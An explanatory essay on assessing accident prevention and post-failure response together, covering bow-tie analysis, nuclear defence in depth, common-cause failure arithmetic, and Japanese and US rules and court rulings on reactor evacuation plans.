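# Judging prevention and post-failure response together when separate rules govern them

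## What separates prevention from response, and how layers combine

Most hazardous activities have one set of safeguards that makes a failure less likely and another that limits the harm if a failure happens. For example, a city's fire code requires building owners to keep wiring sound and store flammable material away from heat, and the fire brigade comes if a fire starts anyway. The inspectors who enforce the code and the crews who respond to fires often work for different offices. The inspectors' office measures its success by violations corrected, and the crews' office by minutes to arrival.

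Both offices can do well by those measures while a building stays dangerous. Suppose a new tower passes every inspection and the fire engines in its district always arrive on time, but none of the brigade's ladders can reach the top ten floors. Nobody had the job of checking whether the brigade could fight a fire in that tower, because the inspectors checked only the building and the fire chief only the brigade. Regulators of reactors, oil wells and banks have faced versions of this problem, and it now affects the companies that build the most capable AI models.

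The *top event* is the loss of control that divides prevention from response. *Prevention* means measures that act before it and make it less likely. *Response* means measures that act after it and reduce the harm that follows, including detection, containment, notification and repair. A measure is classified by when it acts, not when somebody pays for it. Escape stairs are built into the tower from the start because of the fire code, but they belong to response because they help people only after a fire has begun. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) use "response" in much the same way in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, where they include advance preparations that reduce damage after it has started.

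### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers draw this division as a bow-tie diagram. The knot in the middle is the top event, which Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) defines in *Using our bowtie risk analysis* (2023) as the moment when people lose control over a hazard. On the left are threats, or possible causes such as worn wiring or a dropped cigarette, and on the right are possible consequences. Lines connect each threat and consequence to the knot, and barriers sit across these lines. Barriers on the left prevent a threat from causing the top event, while those on the right prevent the top event from leading to a particular consequence or make that consequence milder.

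The bow-tie diagram joins two older tools. A fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and an event tree traces the failure forward to its possible outcomes. The first bow-ties seem to date from a 1979 course at Imperial Chemical Industries in Australia, according to *Bow-tie analysis* (2019), a method sheet from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH). Interest grew after the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, and Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the early 1990s. In *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority credits the oil and gas industry of the 1990s with making it a practical tool.

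*Getting started with using the bowtie models*, from the same authority, describes one more element, the escalation factor, which is a reason why a barrier might not work. For example, a locked gate might keep a fire engine from reaching a fire. Escalation factors are the most useful part of the diagram for judging prevention and response together, because the same factor can appear on both sides. A power cut may stop a cooling pump on the left, the prevention side, and silence the warning sirens on the right, the response side. An analyst who fills in the two sides on different days can write "loss of power" twice without noticing that it is a single event.

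The usual bow-tie has no numbers that would expose the mistake. *The bowtie method*, a 2016 review in the journal *Safety Science*, distinguishes quantitative bow-ties from qualitative ones, which are meant to explain a risk to an audience. In a qualitative bow-tie, eight barriers look better than four even if one fault would remove all eight.

Analysts also have to choose the top event, the event at the center of the bow-tie diagram, and their choice can change whether a measure counts as prevention or response. In *Bow-Tie Diagram*, the UK Ministry of Defence uses structural damage to a ship from a fire or explosion in its magazine as the top event. Sprinklers in the magazine then count as prevention, since they act before the damage. If the top event were ignition, the same sprinklers would be response. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, gives the example of a system that protects process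 equipment against overpressure. The system is preventive in relation to a release of the contents, but protective in relation to the overpressure.

Sklet also describes a typical accident in a process plant as a chain of events in which corrosion or a badly assembled flange causes a leak, then a fire, then deaths. Five barriers come before the leak, including inspection for corrosion and a leak test. Four come after it: shutting down the process, disconnecting ignition sources, drenching the fire and providing escape routes. If one statute makes an agency responsible for everything up to the leak, and another makes a second agency responsible for everything from the fire onward, neither agency has a duty to check that disconnecting the ignition sources works, because that happens between the leak and the fire.

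### Five levels of defence

Nuclear engineers have worked out the idea of layered safety in the most detail. They call it defence in depth, which means using several layers so that safety does not depend on any one of them. A layer is a safeguard, or a group of safeguards with a single aim, that can stop or limit harm when others have failed. The standard text is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), known as INSAG-10 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote it. It sets out five levels, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails.

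| Level | Objective | Main means | Side of the top event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation | Prevention |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance | Prevention |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features; accident procedures | Prevention |
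| 4 | Control severe conditions and keep the accident from getting worse | Complementary measures; accident management | Mostly prevention |
| | **Top event: significant radioactive release** | | |
| 5 | Reduce the radiological consequences of the release | Off-site emergency response | Response |

The design basis in Level 3 is the set of accidents the designers planned for. If the top event were damage to the reactor core instead of a release, the line between prevention and response would run through the middle of Level 4. The advisory group recognized this, describing accident management as both preventive and mitigatory in relation to core damage, but as essentially preventive in relation to the off-site response. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Defence in Depth*, a regulator's current account of the same five levels, describes a wider overlap between prevention and mitigation.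 Levels 1 and 2 are prevention only, the two mix from Level 3, and only mitigation remains once an accident has become severe.

Early versions of the scheme had three levels, all inside the plant. Engineers extended it after severe accidents, including the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 then drew attention to what off-site emergency planning has to do. Response to a release was thus a late addition, and under INSAG-10 public authorities take the protective action, on the advice of the operator and the regulator. Off-site response, which is Level 5 of the scheme, may still be the least finished part. After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency published a booklet for regulators that, NucNet reported, included Level 5 among the areas where further work may be needed.

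The advisory group put prevention first because a plant close to its normal state behaves in ways that engineers know well. Once the plant has left that state, its performance generally gets worse, so late measures have to work in poorer conditions and their effect is harder to predict. But the group did not think this justified neglecting the later levels. It wrote that dismissing off-site plans would be inconsistent with defence in depth, even where the earlier levels look strong. The people responsible should draw up the plans and test them before a plant starts operating. An operator also may not use accident management to excuse a deficient design.

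### The arithmetic

Suppose that some initiating event, such as a broken pipe, happens *f* times a year, and that three prevention layers stand between it and the top event. Then:

expected harm per year = f × q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × H

Here q₁ is the probability that the first layer fails. q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities that the second and third layers fail, *given that every earlier layer has failed*. H is the expected harm that remains after the response, given that prevention has failed.

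If one initiating event occurs each year and each of the three layers fails one time in ten, the top event happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years on average. If the harm is 10 units when the response works and 100 when it fails, and the response fails 20% of the time, then H = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. Expected harm is therefore 0.001 × 28 = 0.028 units a year.

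Whatever causes prevention to fail may also hinder the response. A flood that disables the pumps, for example, may also cover the evacuation road. If the response fails 80% of the time in those conditions, H becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82, and expected harm is 0.082 a year, about three times the earlier figure.

Both regulators may have calculated correctly. The prevention regulator found that the top event occurs once in a thousand years. The response regulator measured a 20% failure rate in drills, perhaps held on dry days, and that rate is right for dry days. The mistake comes from multiplying the two results, because the calculation requires the response failure rate on days when prevention has failed.

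Better drill results widen this gap. If the response fails in only 1% of drills, H is 10.9 and the estimate of expected harm is 0.0109 a year. But if the shared cause still pushes the failure rate to 80%, the true figure remains 0.082, which is now seven and a half times the estimate.

Dependence among the prevention layers can increase expected harm far more. Suppose that the second and third layers each fail half the time when the layers before them have failed. Top events then occur 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 times a year, and with the weakened response the expected harm is about 2 units a year, more than seventy times the original estimate. A shared cause of failure on the response side can raise the harm per top event to at most 100 units in this example, the harm with no response at all.

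Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the same product rule for human extinction. The probability that a given risk ends in extinction is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that it becomes a catastrophe, g the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Halving any one of the three halves p, so they advise comparing relative rather than absolute changes. The rule needs care when the response reduces harm without removing it. In the example with independent layers, halving the failure rate of one prevention layer cuts expected harm from 0.028 to 0.014, but halving the failure rate of the response cuts it only to 0.019, because even a successful response leaves 10 units of harm.

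Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers, though one of their recommendations concerns such an interaction. They recommend making sure that a disaster cannot block the planned response to it, as a power outage would if people could read the plan only on a computer.

### Shared causes

Layers are *independent* if the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. q₂ is then the second layer's ordinary failure rate, so engineers can test each layer separately and multiply the failure rates. A *common-cause failure* occurs when several layers fail through one shared cause. Such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. For example, a spare pump adds little if the same flood reaches both pumps.

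Independence helps regulators because it makes very low probabilities testable. Engineers can observe a one-in-ten failure rate in a few dozen trials, but they would need thousands to establish a one-in-a-thousand rate for a single safeguard, and rare accidents will not provide that many. According to INSAG-10, when there are several independent levels, each component can have a moderate reliability that experience can confirm. With fewer levels, or levels that are not fully independent, each must meet a stricter requirement, and the data for checking it become scarce.

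The simplest way to put a number on a shared cause is the beta-factor model, which the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. Take two layers that each fail with probability p. Let β be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause common to both. A layer's failure probability then has two parts: βp from the shared cause, and (1−β)p from causes of its own. Both layers fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail for its own reasons at the same time:

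P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability that both layers fail from a shared cause is 0.01, and the probability that they fail separately by coincidence is 0.09² = 0.0081. The total is about 0.018, compared with 0.01 for independent layers. Once the first layer has failed, the second therefore fails about 18% of the time, rather than the 10% expected if the layers were independent.

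This correction grows as the layers improve. With p = 0.01 and the same β, both layers fail with probability 0.00108, nearly eleven times the independent figure of 0.0001. The coincidence term shrinks with the square of p, while the shared term shrinks only in proportion to p, so for good layers almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. At that point, spending to make the two layers less alike reduces risk more than spending to improve each layer separately.

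Estimating β is the hard part. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with Idaho National Laboratory, groups components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and treats each group as a candidate for common-cause failure. They also warn that modelling uncertainties can sometimes overstate the danger. This method suits prevention and response poorly. A reactor's cooling system and a fleet of evacuation buses have no manufacturer in common, but they may be exposed to the same earthquake, depend on the same power grid, or be planned on the same belief that a wave will never top the sea wall. Records of component failures contain little about any of these. INSAG-10 lists common-cause effects, organisation and safety culture among the things that probabilistic studies handle poorly. AI developers face a similar difficulty because different safety techniques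 can share failure modes.

Natural hazards are the clearest shared causes. The IAEA group warned that fire, flooding or an earthquake could cause an accident and at the same time block the means of coping with it. People can be a shared cause too, as when an operator misreads the situation, starts an accident and then switches off the system that would have contained it. The group saw errors of this general kind, wrong actions rather than omitted ones, in the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A shared cause can also originate far outside the system. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision of two airliners on a runway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recount that a terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes there, and the congestion ended the usual practice of keeping taxiing and departing aircraft on separate routes.

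Two agencies can be independent of each other, with separate staff and budgets, while the layers they supervise fail together in the same flood. Layers can also be independent while the people responsible for them plan together, which is what INSAG-10 recommends. It recommends that the failure of one layer should not cause another to fail, and that planners should integrate the on-site response, the off-site response and accident management. Joint planning can help keep layers independent, because planners who never meet are unlikely to find out that their layers depend on the same road. Courts in Japan have had to decide what independence requires when the layer is an evacuation plan.

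Full independence is an ideal. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission expects independence "to the extent achievable", and expects the evidence for a plant's safety to cover external hazards that could breach several levels at once.

### Dividing the money

The same dependence appears in budgets. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished between a person's efforts to make a possible loss less likely, which they called self-protection, and efforts to make it smaller, which they called self-insurance. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, credit them with the distinction and apply it to the security of whole countries.

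Let x be spending on prevention and y spending on response. The chance of the top event, p(x), falls as x rises, and the loss if it happens, L(y), falls as y rises. Society wants to minimise the total of expected loss and spending:

p(x)L(y) + x + y

At the cheapest mix, the last unit of money on each side saves exactly one unit of expected loss. Writing p′ and L′ for the slopes of the two curves, the conditions are:

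−p′(x) · L(y) = 1 and −p(x) · L′(y) = 1

The right amount of prevention, x, depends on how bad an accident would be after the response, because L(y) appears in the condition for x. Likewise, the right amount of response, y, depends on how often accidents will happen, because p(x) appears in the condition for y. A regulator who knows only about prevention, or only about response, therefore cannot work out the right amount of it.

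An invented example shows how large the error can be. Let p(x) = 1/(1+x) and L(y) = 125/(1+y), so with no spending the loss is certain and costs 125. The best mix is to spend 4 on prevention and 4 on response, which leaves an expected loss of 5 and a total cost of 13. If two regulators work separately and each assumes the other half does not exist, each requires about 10.2 of spending, and the total cost is 21.4, or 8.4 more than the best mix. If each instead assumes the other half cuts the expected loss to a twenty-fifth, each requires only about 1.2, the expected loss is 25, and the total cost is 27.5. In both cases, each regulator correctly minimised cost under its own assumption about the other half.

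The problem in this example is that each regulator works from a fixed guess about the other's spending. If each could see what the other was actually spending and adjusted in turn, the two would close in on 4 and 4 without a merger. But the example makes their task look easier than it can be, because it assumes that the loss L depends only on y. With a shared cause, spending on prevention changes which accidents get through. Good flood walls stop ordinary floods, but a flood high enough to top them also closes the roads. L then depends on x as well as y, and the regulators would have to exchange accident scenarios as well as budget figures.

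Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach the related conclusion that a large budget should usually be spread across all the layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. They make an exception for a layer that money can hardly improve. For example, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, there may be little anyone can do to keep the damage from becoming global, so money does more good when spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies.

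The spending model treats prevention and response as substitutes, whereas INSAG-10 does not let strength at one level excuse weakness at another. The Canadian regulator reports that vendors of new reactor designs rely less on Levels 4 and 5, and that they justify this by claiming that stronger prevention makes serious accidents less probable. The model supports this argument, since a lower p(x) reduces the value of every unit spent on response. But the argument is only as good as the estimate of p(x), and nobody can check a very small probability by waiting for accidents. If the estimate is ten times too low, the response will be needed ten times as often as expected. A rule against cutting one because the other is strong may require extra spending if the estimate is right, but it protects people in case the estimate is wrong.

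### Three ways in which rules are separate

Lawmakers and officials can separate prevention from response by giving them to different agencies, putting them in different statutes, or applying different tests within one agency.

The division between prevention and response is easiest to spot when separate agencies handle them. The people who study how a plant might fail do not run evacuations, and those who plan evacuations may never see the accident sequences. No one is then assigned to estimate the conditional failure probability, which requires both kinds of knowledge.

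Separate statutes can have the same effect even when the officials who apply them work in the same building, because the statute determines what an official may take into account. A reviewer may notice that the only road out of town floods in the same storm that threatens the plant, and still be legally unable to refuse the licence for that reason.

When one agency applies different tests to prevention and response, the difference is harder to see because a single approval covers both. INSAG-10 contains a mild example. Engineers make deliberately pessimistic assumptions at the first three levels and rely more on best estimates at Levels 4 and 5. This makes sense because crews in a real emergency need realistic forecasts, but multiplying a pessimistic figure for prevention by a realistic figure for response does not give the expected harm. In a cruder version, an agency would test the hardware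 used for prevention but check only that a written response plan exists.

These forms of separation can occur together. In Japan, one body reviews the reactor under one act, and local governments write the evacuation plan under another.

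## Japan's reactors: evacuation plans outside the safety review

Japan adopted this division when it rebuilt its nuclear regulation after the Fukushima Daiichi accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded its emergency generators and switchboards. Three reactor cores melted, and by late August about 146,500 people had evacuated. These figures come from *東海第二原子力発電所運転差止等請求事件* (Courts of Japan, 2021), the Mito District Court's judgment on whether the Tokai No. 2 reactor could operate. In 2012 parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent five-member commission, so that the same organisation would no longer both regulate and promote nuclear power.

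### Who checks the plant and who checks the plan

The authority reviews the plant under rules that cover Levels 1 to 4 of the five levels of defence. Measures against severe accidents, which belong to Level 4, became a legal requirement only with the 2012 reform. Level 5, the response to a radioactive release, is governed by two other statutes, a general one on disasters and one on nuclear emergencies. Under these statutes, prefectures and municipalities write the off-site plan, which covers evacuation, sheltering and iodine tablets. Japanese courts call it the evacuation plan.

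The authority still influences these plans because it writes the guidelines they must follow. Under the guidelines, once a plant reaches the most serious of three emergency stages, everyone within about 5 km leaves before any radioactive release. People between about 5 and 30 km away stay indoors at first. If radioactive material escapes, monitoring teams measure the radiation. Residents then leave within hours where it exceeds 500 microsieverts an hour, and within about a week where it exceeds 20. Staff at inspection sites along the way check vehicles for contamination.

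According to the Sendai High Court's judgment on the Onagawa plant (published by Courts of Japan), a regional council next considers the local plans together. Its members come from the Cabinet Office, the authority's secretariat, other ministries and the prefecture, while the municipalities and the power company attend as observers. The council helps local governments develop their plans, then confirms that the plans are specific and reasonable in light of the guidelines. A national council endorses the confirmation. The authority's approval of a reactor does not depend on the confirmation or the endorsement.

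In a 2016 document the authority explained why it had left Level 5 out of its rules. It argued that Japanese law already assigns emergency duties to the state, local governments and power companies, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency does not ask countries to put all five levels into their rules for operators. It added that governments and companies were drawing up effective plans and testing them in drills, and that Level 5 was therefore secure in practice as well as in law.

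The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a campaign group, had pressed the authority to include Level 5 from the start. In *Judgement Handed down in Tokai Daini NPP Lawsuit*, CNIC co-director Ban Hideyuki recalls the authority replying in 2012 that evacuation was the job of local governments. By his account, it also said that keeping the 1964 siting guidelines, which called for a thinly populated area around each reactor, would have meant either abolishing nuclear plants or asking residents to move. Ban believes the authority feared that plants would never restart if it kept the guidelines.

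This is one side's memory of a negotiation, but the Mito court also had doubts about the siting guidelines. It found them useless for evacuation because they were based on an accident so mild that the thinly populated area fitted inside the plant's site. The authority had then dropped the idea of such an area instead of applying it to a realistic accident. The court questioned whether any plan could protect people without a limit on how many lived nearby. It wrote that if governments could not produce a workable plan, the only remedy would be for the authority to examine the surrounding population when it licensed a reactor. But the court did not call the rules unreasonable, because the state has a legal duty to do all it can to prepare for disasters.

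The authority is right that international standards leave each country free to arrange its own laws. But its legal arguments concern who is responsible for evacuation, and assigning duties clearly does not ensure that a plan works. Its remaining argument is that the plans were effective in practice, but most of the plans for Tokai No. 2 did not yet exist.

### Tokai No. 2: a missing level as a danger in itself

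Tokai No. 2 is a single 1,100-megawatt reactor on the Pacific coast, about 130 km north of Tokyo. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, opened it in 1978. The authority approved the upgraded design in September 2018, and in November it allowed the plant to run 20 years beyond the normal 40-year limit. By the September approval, three of the 14 municipalities within 30 km had adopted an evacuation plan.

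Opponents had sued in 2012, and 224 of them were plaintiffs when the Mito District Court ruled on 18 March 2021. The nearest lived 1.7 km from the reactor and the furthest more than 1,000 km away, in Kagoshima. Japanese courts can stop an activity that poses a "concrete danger" to someone's life or health. Japan Atomic Power argued that the plaintiffs therefore had to show which of them the reactor would harm and how.

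The court disagreed. It reasoned that plaintiffs should not have to prove that a cause of an accident was likely, because nobody can predict when an earthquake will strike or how strong it will be. Nor should they be able to demand absolute safety, which no technology can offer. The court therefore judged safety by defence in depth, the method that Japanese law had adopted for coping with this uncertainty. It held that if any of the method's five levels is missing or inadequate, the plant is not safe and nearby residents face a concrete danger.

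The court would rely on the authority's approval for Levels 1 to 4 unless the standards were unreasonable or the review contained a serious error or omission. Because the company held the technical documents, the court required it to show that neither was the case. The company did so, and the court rejected the plaintiffs' arguments about earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic ash, fire, severe accidents and ageing equipment. The authority had not reviewed Level 5, so the judges examined the evacuation plans themselves.

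The judges found that 939,585 people lived within 30 km, 64,646 of them in the inner zone. When the hearings closed in July 2020, five of the 14 municipalities had evacuation plans. All five were in the outer zone, and they had about 138,500 residents in the area, or 15% of the total. None of the four municipalities with residents in the inner zone, who would have to leave first, had finished a plan. Mito would have to send 270,783 people to 40 other municipalities, and in March 2020 its mayor could not tell the city assembly when its plan would be ready.

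Traffic was the main difficulty. In 2013 the prefecture modelled an evacuation in which 60% of people in the outer zone left without waiting for instructions. In the model, 90% of people in the inner zone took 15 hours to leave it, or 35.5 hours if the main expressway was closed. Later modelling suggested that having police direct traffic and changing some routes could roughly halve the time. The court concluded that the evacuation would work only if some 875,000 people in the outer zone agreed to stay indoors while people in the inner zone left. To do that, they would need good reason to believe that their houses were safe to shelter in and that somebody would tell them promptly when to go.

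The court also asked how the plans would fare after a large earthquake, because an earthquake is one of the events most likely to defeat the plant's own defences. It was in effect considering the conditional failure probability, although it put no number on it. The plans made no specific provision for people whose houses were too damaged to shelter in, and they set no alternative routes in case roads were cut. Several local governments listed backup evacuation destinations, or a headquarters that would keep working, as future tasks. The court judged that the area was far from having a workable plan and the means to carry it out.

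The 79 plaintiffs who lived within 30 km of the plant won. The other 145 lost, because the authority's guidelines do not require anyone to prepare evacuation measures in advance beyond that distance.

For Level 5, the court asked for a workable plan under the authority's own guidelines and the means to carry it out. It did not demand perfection of every level. Tokai missed the Level 5 standard by a wide margin, so the court did not have to decide how good a finished plan must be.

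Another weakness of the Mito rule is that it does not account for how unlikely a release is. In a hypothetical example, plant A has a release once in 100,000 years and its evacuation plan fails one time in ten, while plant B has a release once in a million years and has no plan. Residents near either plant would face a release without a working evacuation plan once in a million years, but the rule would close only plant B.

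The best defence of the rule is that such low figures for releases are hard to check. Suppose both estimates are wrong and each plant has a release once in 10,000 years. Residents near plant A then face an unprotected release once in 100,000 years, and residents near plant B once in 10,000. Plant B relies entirely on its release estimate, while plant A also relies on evacuation failing only one time in ten, which drills can at least partly test.

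The court did not fully follow this reasoning. It held that for residents beyond 30 km, the lack of an evacuation plan did not in itself create a concrete danger as long as Levels 1 to 4 were adequate, which let good prevention make up for a missing response.

Japan Atomic Power appealed to the Tokyo High Court. The Mito court had not made its order provisionally enforceable, so the order does not bind the company until the appeals end. Construction work has also delayed the restart. The reactor had produced no electricity since 2011, as Ban points out, and in August 2024 the company postponed completion of its safety work to December 2026, after defects were found in the foundations of a new sea wall.

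### Onagawa: a plan with official confirmation

Seventeen people who lived between 5 and 30 km from Onagawa No. 2, a Tohoku Electric Power reactor in Miyagi prefecture, argued only that the evacuation plan of the prefecture and the city of Ishinomaki would not work. They offered no evidence that the reactor was likely to have an accident.

In May 2023 the Sendai District Court dismissed the case without examining the plan. It reasoned that even if the plan was useless, the residents had not proved any danger of an accident that would require evacuation.

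Under this test, an evacuation plan hardly matters in court. Residents lose if they cannot prove that a dangerous release is likely, however bad the plan is. If they could prove it, they would probably win without having to criticise the plan. At most, a good plan might help a power company defend a plant whose accident prevention had already been shown to be weak.

Sixteen of the residents appealed. On 27 November 2024 the Sendai High Court also ruled against them, but for different reasons. It accepted that a plan unable to perform the function of Level 5 would create a presumption of concrete danger, regardless of the other four levels. The residents would not first have to prove that the reactor was unsafe. At Onagawa, however, the regional council had confirmed the plan in March 2020 and the national council had endorsed it that June. The High Court held that this made the plan reasonable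 on its face, and that the residents had to prove otherwise.

The High Court also said that independence means the failure of one level must not impair another, but that the levels may complement each other and their combined strength protects people. This agrees with INSAG-10, the international text on the five levels. The court concluded that what each level needs from the others has to be clear, and that the plant may have to keep an accident within limits that the local response can handle. If the response needs more help, the court said, regulators should consider stricter requirements for the plant.

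For Onagawa, the question is how soon a release could begin and how far the evacuation would have got by then. The court required the residents to answer it by specifying the mechanism and form of the release and then showing at which step the plan would fail. Otherwise, the court reasoned, they would be asking for a plan that could cope with any accident, while Japanese disaster law aims only to reduce harm.

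The Sendai High Court had a point, because a plan can only be judged against some kind of accident. A plan that works if the release comes two days after the first alarm may fail if it comes after two hours. But the court added that problems were merely abstract if they arose from an accident whose likelihood was unclear. Residents who wanted to criticise the response therefore still had to prove something about prevention. The court does not in principle let confidence in the reactor excuse a weak evacuation plan, but its burden of proof can have that effect, because the safer a reactor looks, the harder it is to show that any particular release is likely.

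The residents also lacked the expertise and documents to describe such a release. The Mito court had made the power company prove its case on Levels 1 to 4 because the company had both, but in Sendai the residents had to set out the accident scenario themselves.

### Buses and inspection sites

Much of the appeal concerned practical details. The residents calculated that one inspection site, in a sports park, would have to check about 33,700 cars, taking about 23 days at a minute per car. That assumes cars pass one at a time, so eight lanes would reduce it to about three days. But the residents also complained that nobody had worked out how many lanes, staff or supplies each site needed, or how many buses were needed for people without cars. The prefecture and the bus association disagreed about who was responsible for calling in the bus companies.

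They thought the plan could be worse than no plan, because people might wait for a bus that never came, or drive towards an inspection site that had not opened and queue while radioactive material blew over them.

Tohoku Electric replied that residents of the outer zone would leave district by district over about a week. Power companies could together send up to 3,000 people to help with monitoring and inspections. Bus companies in Miyagi owned 2,468 vehicles, and five other prefectures in the region had another 8,652.

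The High Court did not decide whether these resources were sufficient. It held that conditions in an emergency would depend on the accident, the weather and where people were, so officials could settle such matters at the time. It therefore found that the regional council's failure to discuss them was not a serious omission.

Some of these matters, such as which districts lie downwind, can't be settled until an accident happens. But officials can estimate in advance how many residents have no car and decide who will telephone the bus companies. A count of the available buses is of limited use until someone has estimated how many the evacuation would need. INSAG-10 calls for tests before a plant starts operating, which would leave less to improvisation than the Sendai court accepted.

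The company argued that staff would have time to open the inspection sites while the emergency moved through its stages. But the authority's guidelines, as the Mito court noted, warn that an emergency may reach the most serious stage immediately. The time available at Onagawa would depend on how an accident in that reactor developed, which neither the residents nor the bus companies could be expected to know.

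The two courts also took different views of how people would behave. The Mito judges thought that many people in the outer zone might leave early, and they wanted the plan to give them good reason to stay. The Sendai judges started from the official sequence, in which people stay indoors until told to go, and asked the residents to prove that it would break down. This difference matters because the prefecture's model for Tokai assumed that 60% of people in the outer zone would leave on their own initiative. A survey of residents or a large drill could have given either court better evidence than that assumption.

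The weight that the Sendai court gave to official confirmation raises another difficulty. The court asked whether the councils had made a serious error or omission, much as the Mito court had asked about the authority's review of the reactor. But the authority is an independent commission that judges a company's application, while the regional council helps local governments prepare the plan and then confirms it. One of the council's members is the vice-governor of the prefecture whose plan it is, so although the members may know the plan very well, they are partly checking their own work.

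### Fukui and Mihama: no danger without a release

The same dispute arose over Kansai Electric Power's reactors in Fukui prefecture, where the Fukui District Court refused in 2024 to stop Takahama Nos. 1 to 4 and Mihama No. 3. Courts of Japan's *関西電力株式会社・高浜発電所１～４号機運転差止仮処分* records the Takahama challengers' argument that the planners of each level of protection must neither assume that earlier levels will work nor do less thorough work because later levels exist. The challengers concluded that an inadequate evacuation plan was enough to make the plant dangerous. The court listed whether this was so as a separate issue from whether the plan was actually inadequate.

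In the Mihama case, the district court held that it would be wrong to assume a release without considering Levels 1 to 4 of defence in depth. The challengers appealed, and on 28 November 2025 the Kanazawa branch of the Nagoya High Court ruled against them in a decision published by Courts of Japan. It held that a flaw in the evacuation plan does not by itself show that residents face a concrete danger of radiation from a release, even if defence in depth requires a flawless plan regardless of the other levels.

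The challengers had anticipated this point, arguing that Parliament passed a law on nuclear emergencies because it thought prevention might fail, so the courts should not treat failure as merely theoretical. They also argued that the more serious the harm, the lower the probability needed for it to count as a concrete danger. The court replied briefly that neither the emergency law nor the seriousness of radiation injuries changed its conclusion.

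The Kanazawa court is correct that an evacuation plan, however bad, harms nobody unless there is an accident. It also said that judges have neither technical expertise nor a democratic mandate, so the Nuclear Regulation Authority should decide in the first instance whether a particular reactor may run. That is a good reason for judges to be cautious about earthquakes and ageing pipes, which the authority has examined, but a weaker reason for caution about evacuation plans, because the authority does not review them when it approves a reactor.

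The procedure also made the challengers' task harder. They had asked for a provisional injunction, and the court required evidence close to the standard of a full trial. The Tokai plaintiffs had sought a full trial from the start.

### Assuming a release in order to test the response

The outcomes at Tokai and Onagawa are easier to reconcile than the courts' reasoning. At Tokai most of the population had no evacuation plan, and the judgment records no official confirmation. Under the Sendai High Court's test, those facts would probably have raised the presumption of danger, and Japan Atomic Power might have lost there too. But the Sendai District Court and the Kanazawa court would have dismissed the Tokai claim once they were satisfied with Levels 1 to 4.

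The courts disagree about whether they may assume a release in order to judge the response. A court can do so without contradiction, just as an engineer can ask how often an evacuation would fail after a particular release without claiming that the release is likely. Judging how dangerous the plant is overall also requires an estimate of how often such releases happen. The Mito court treated its answer about evacuation as if it settled how dangerous the plant was overall. The Sendai District Court and the Kanazawa court required proof about releases before they would count a defect in the plan.

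The Sendai High Court came closest to asking for the right comparison, but it expected the wrong people to make it. Power companies already analyse severe accidents for the authority's review of Level 4, to show that their equipment would control them. For evacuation planning, someone would have to take the cases in which that equipment fails, work out when the release would start and how large it would be, and compare the result with the roads, buses and inspection sites around the plant. None of these rulings describes a body that has this duty.

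Ban wants the authority to include Level 5 in its safety review. The same people would then at least review both the accident analysis and the evacuation plan. In the United States, an operating licence already depends on the off-site plan.

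## United States reactors: an operating licence that depends on the evacuation plan

The United States made off-site protection a condition of reactor licences after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. County officials had to write plans for evacuating a far wider area than they had prepared for while engineers were still trying to understand the damage to the reactor. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule, for both new and operating plants, under which it judges on-site and off-site preparations together. It relies on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for findings about the off-site preparations.

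### Who can block a licence

The power company writes the plan for the site, and state and local governments normally write the off-site plan. FEMA reviews the off-site plan and reports whether it is adequate and whether officials could carry it out. The NRC reviews the company's plan, considers FEMA's findings and makes the decision. Under the federal rule (eCFR, *Emergency plans*), a new full-power licence requires "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. The plans must meet 16 standards, including a way to warn residents quickly, an estimate of how long an evacuation would take, and regular exercises.

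State and local governments can refuse to write a plan, and FEMA can report that a plan is inadequate, but only the NRC can refuse the licence. In a licensing hearing, FEMA's finding stands unless another party rebuts it. The NRC may also grant a licence despite defects in the plan if the company shows that they are not significant at that plant, that it will promptly compensate for them, or that there are other compelling reasons to let the plant run. A memorandum between the two agencies, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows the NRC to review the off-site plan itself if FEMA cannot report in a reasonable time.

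For operating plants, the 1980 rule set a four-month deadline for correcting serious deficiencies found by the NRC. If the deadline was missed, the NRC had to decide quickly whether to shut the reactor down or take other action.

Under an exception to this rule, a company may load fuel and test a reactor at up to 5% of full power before anyone has reviewed the off-site plan.

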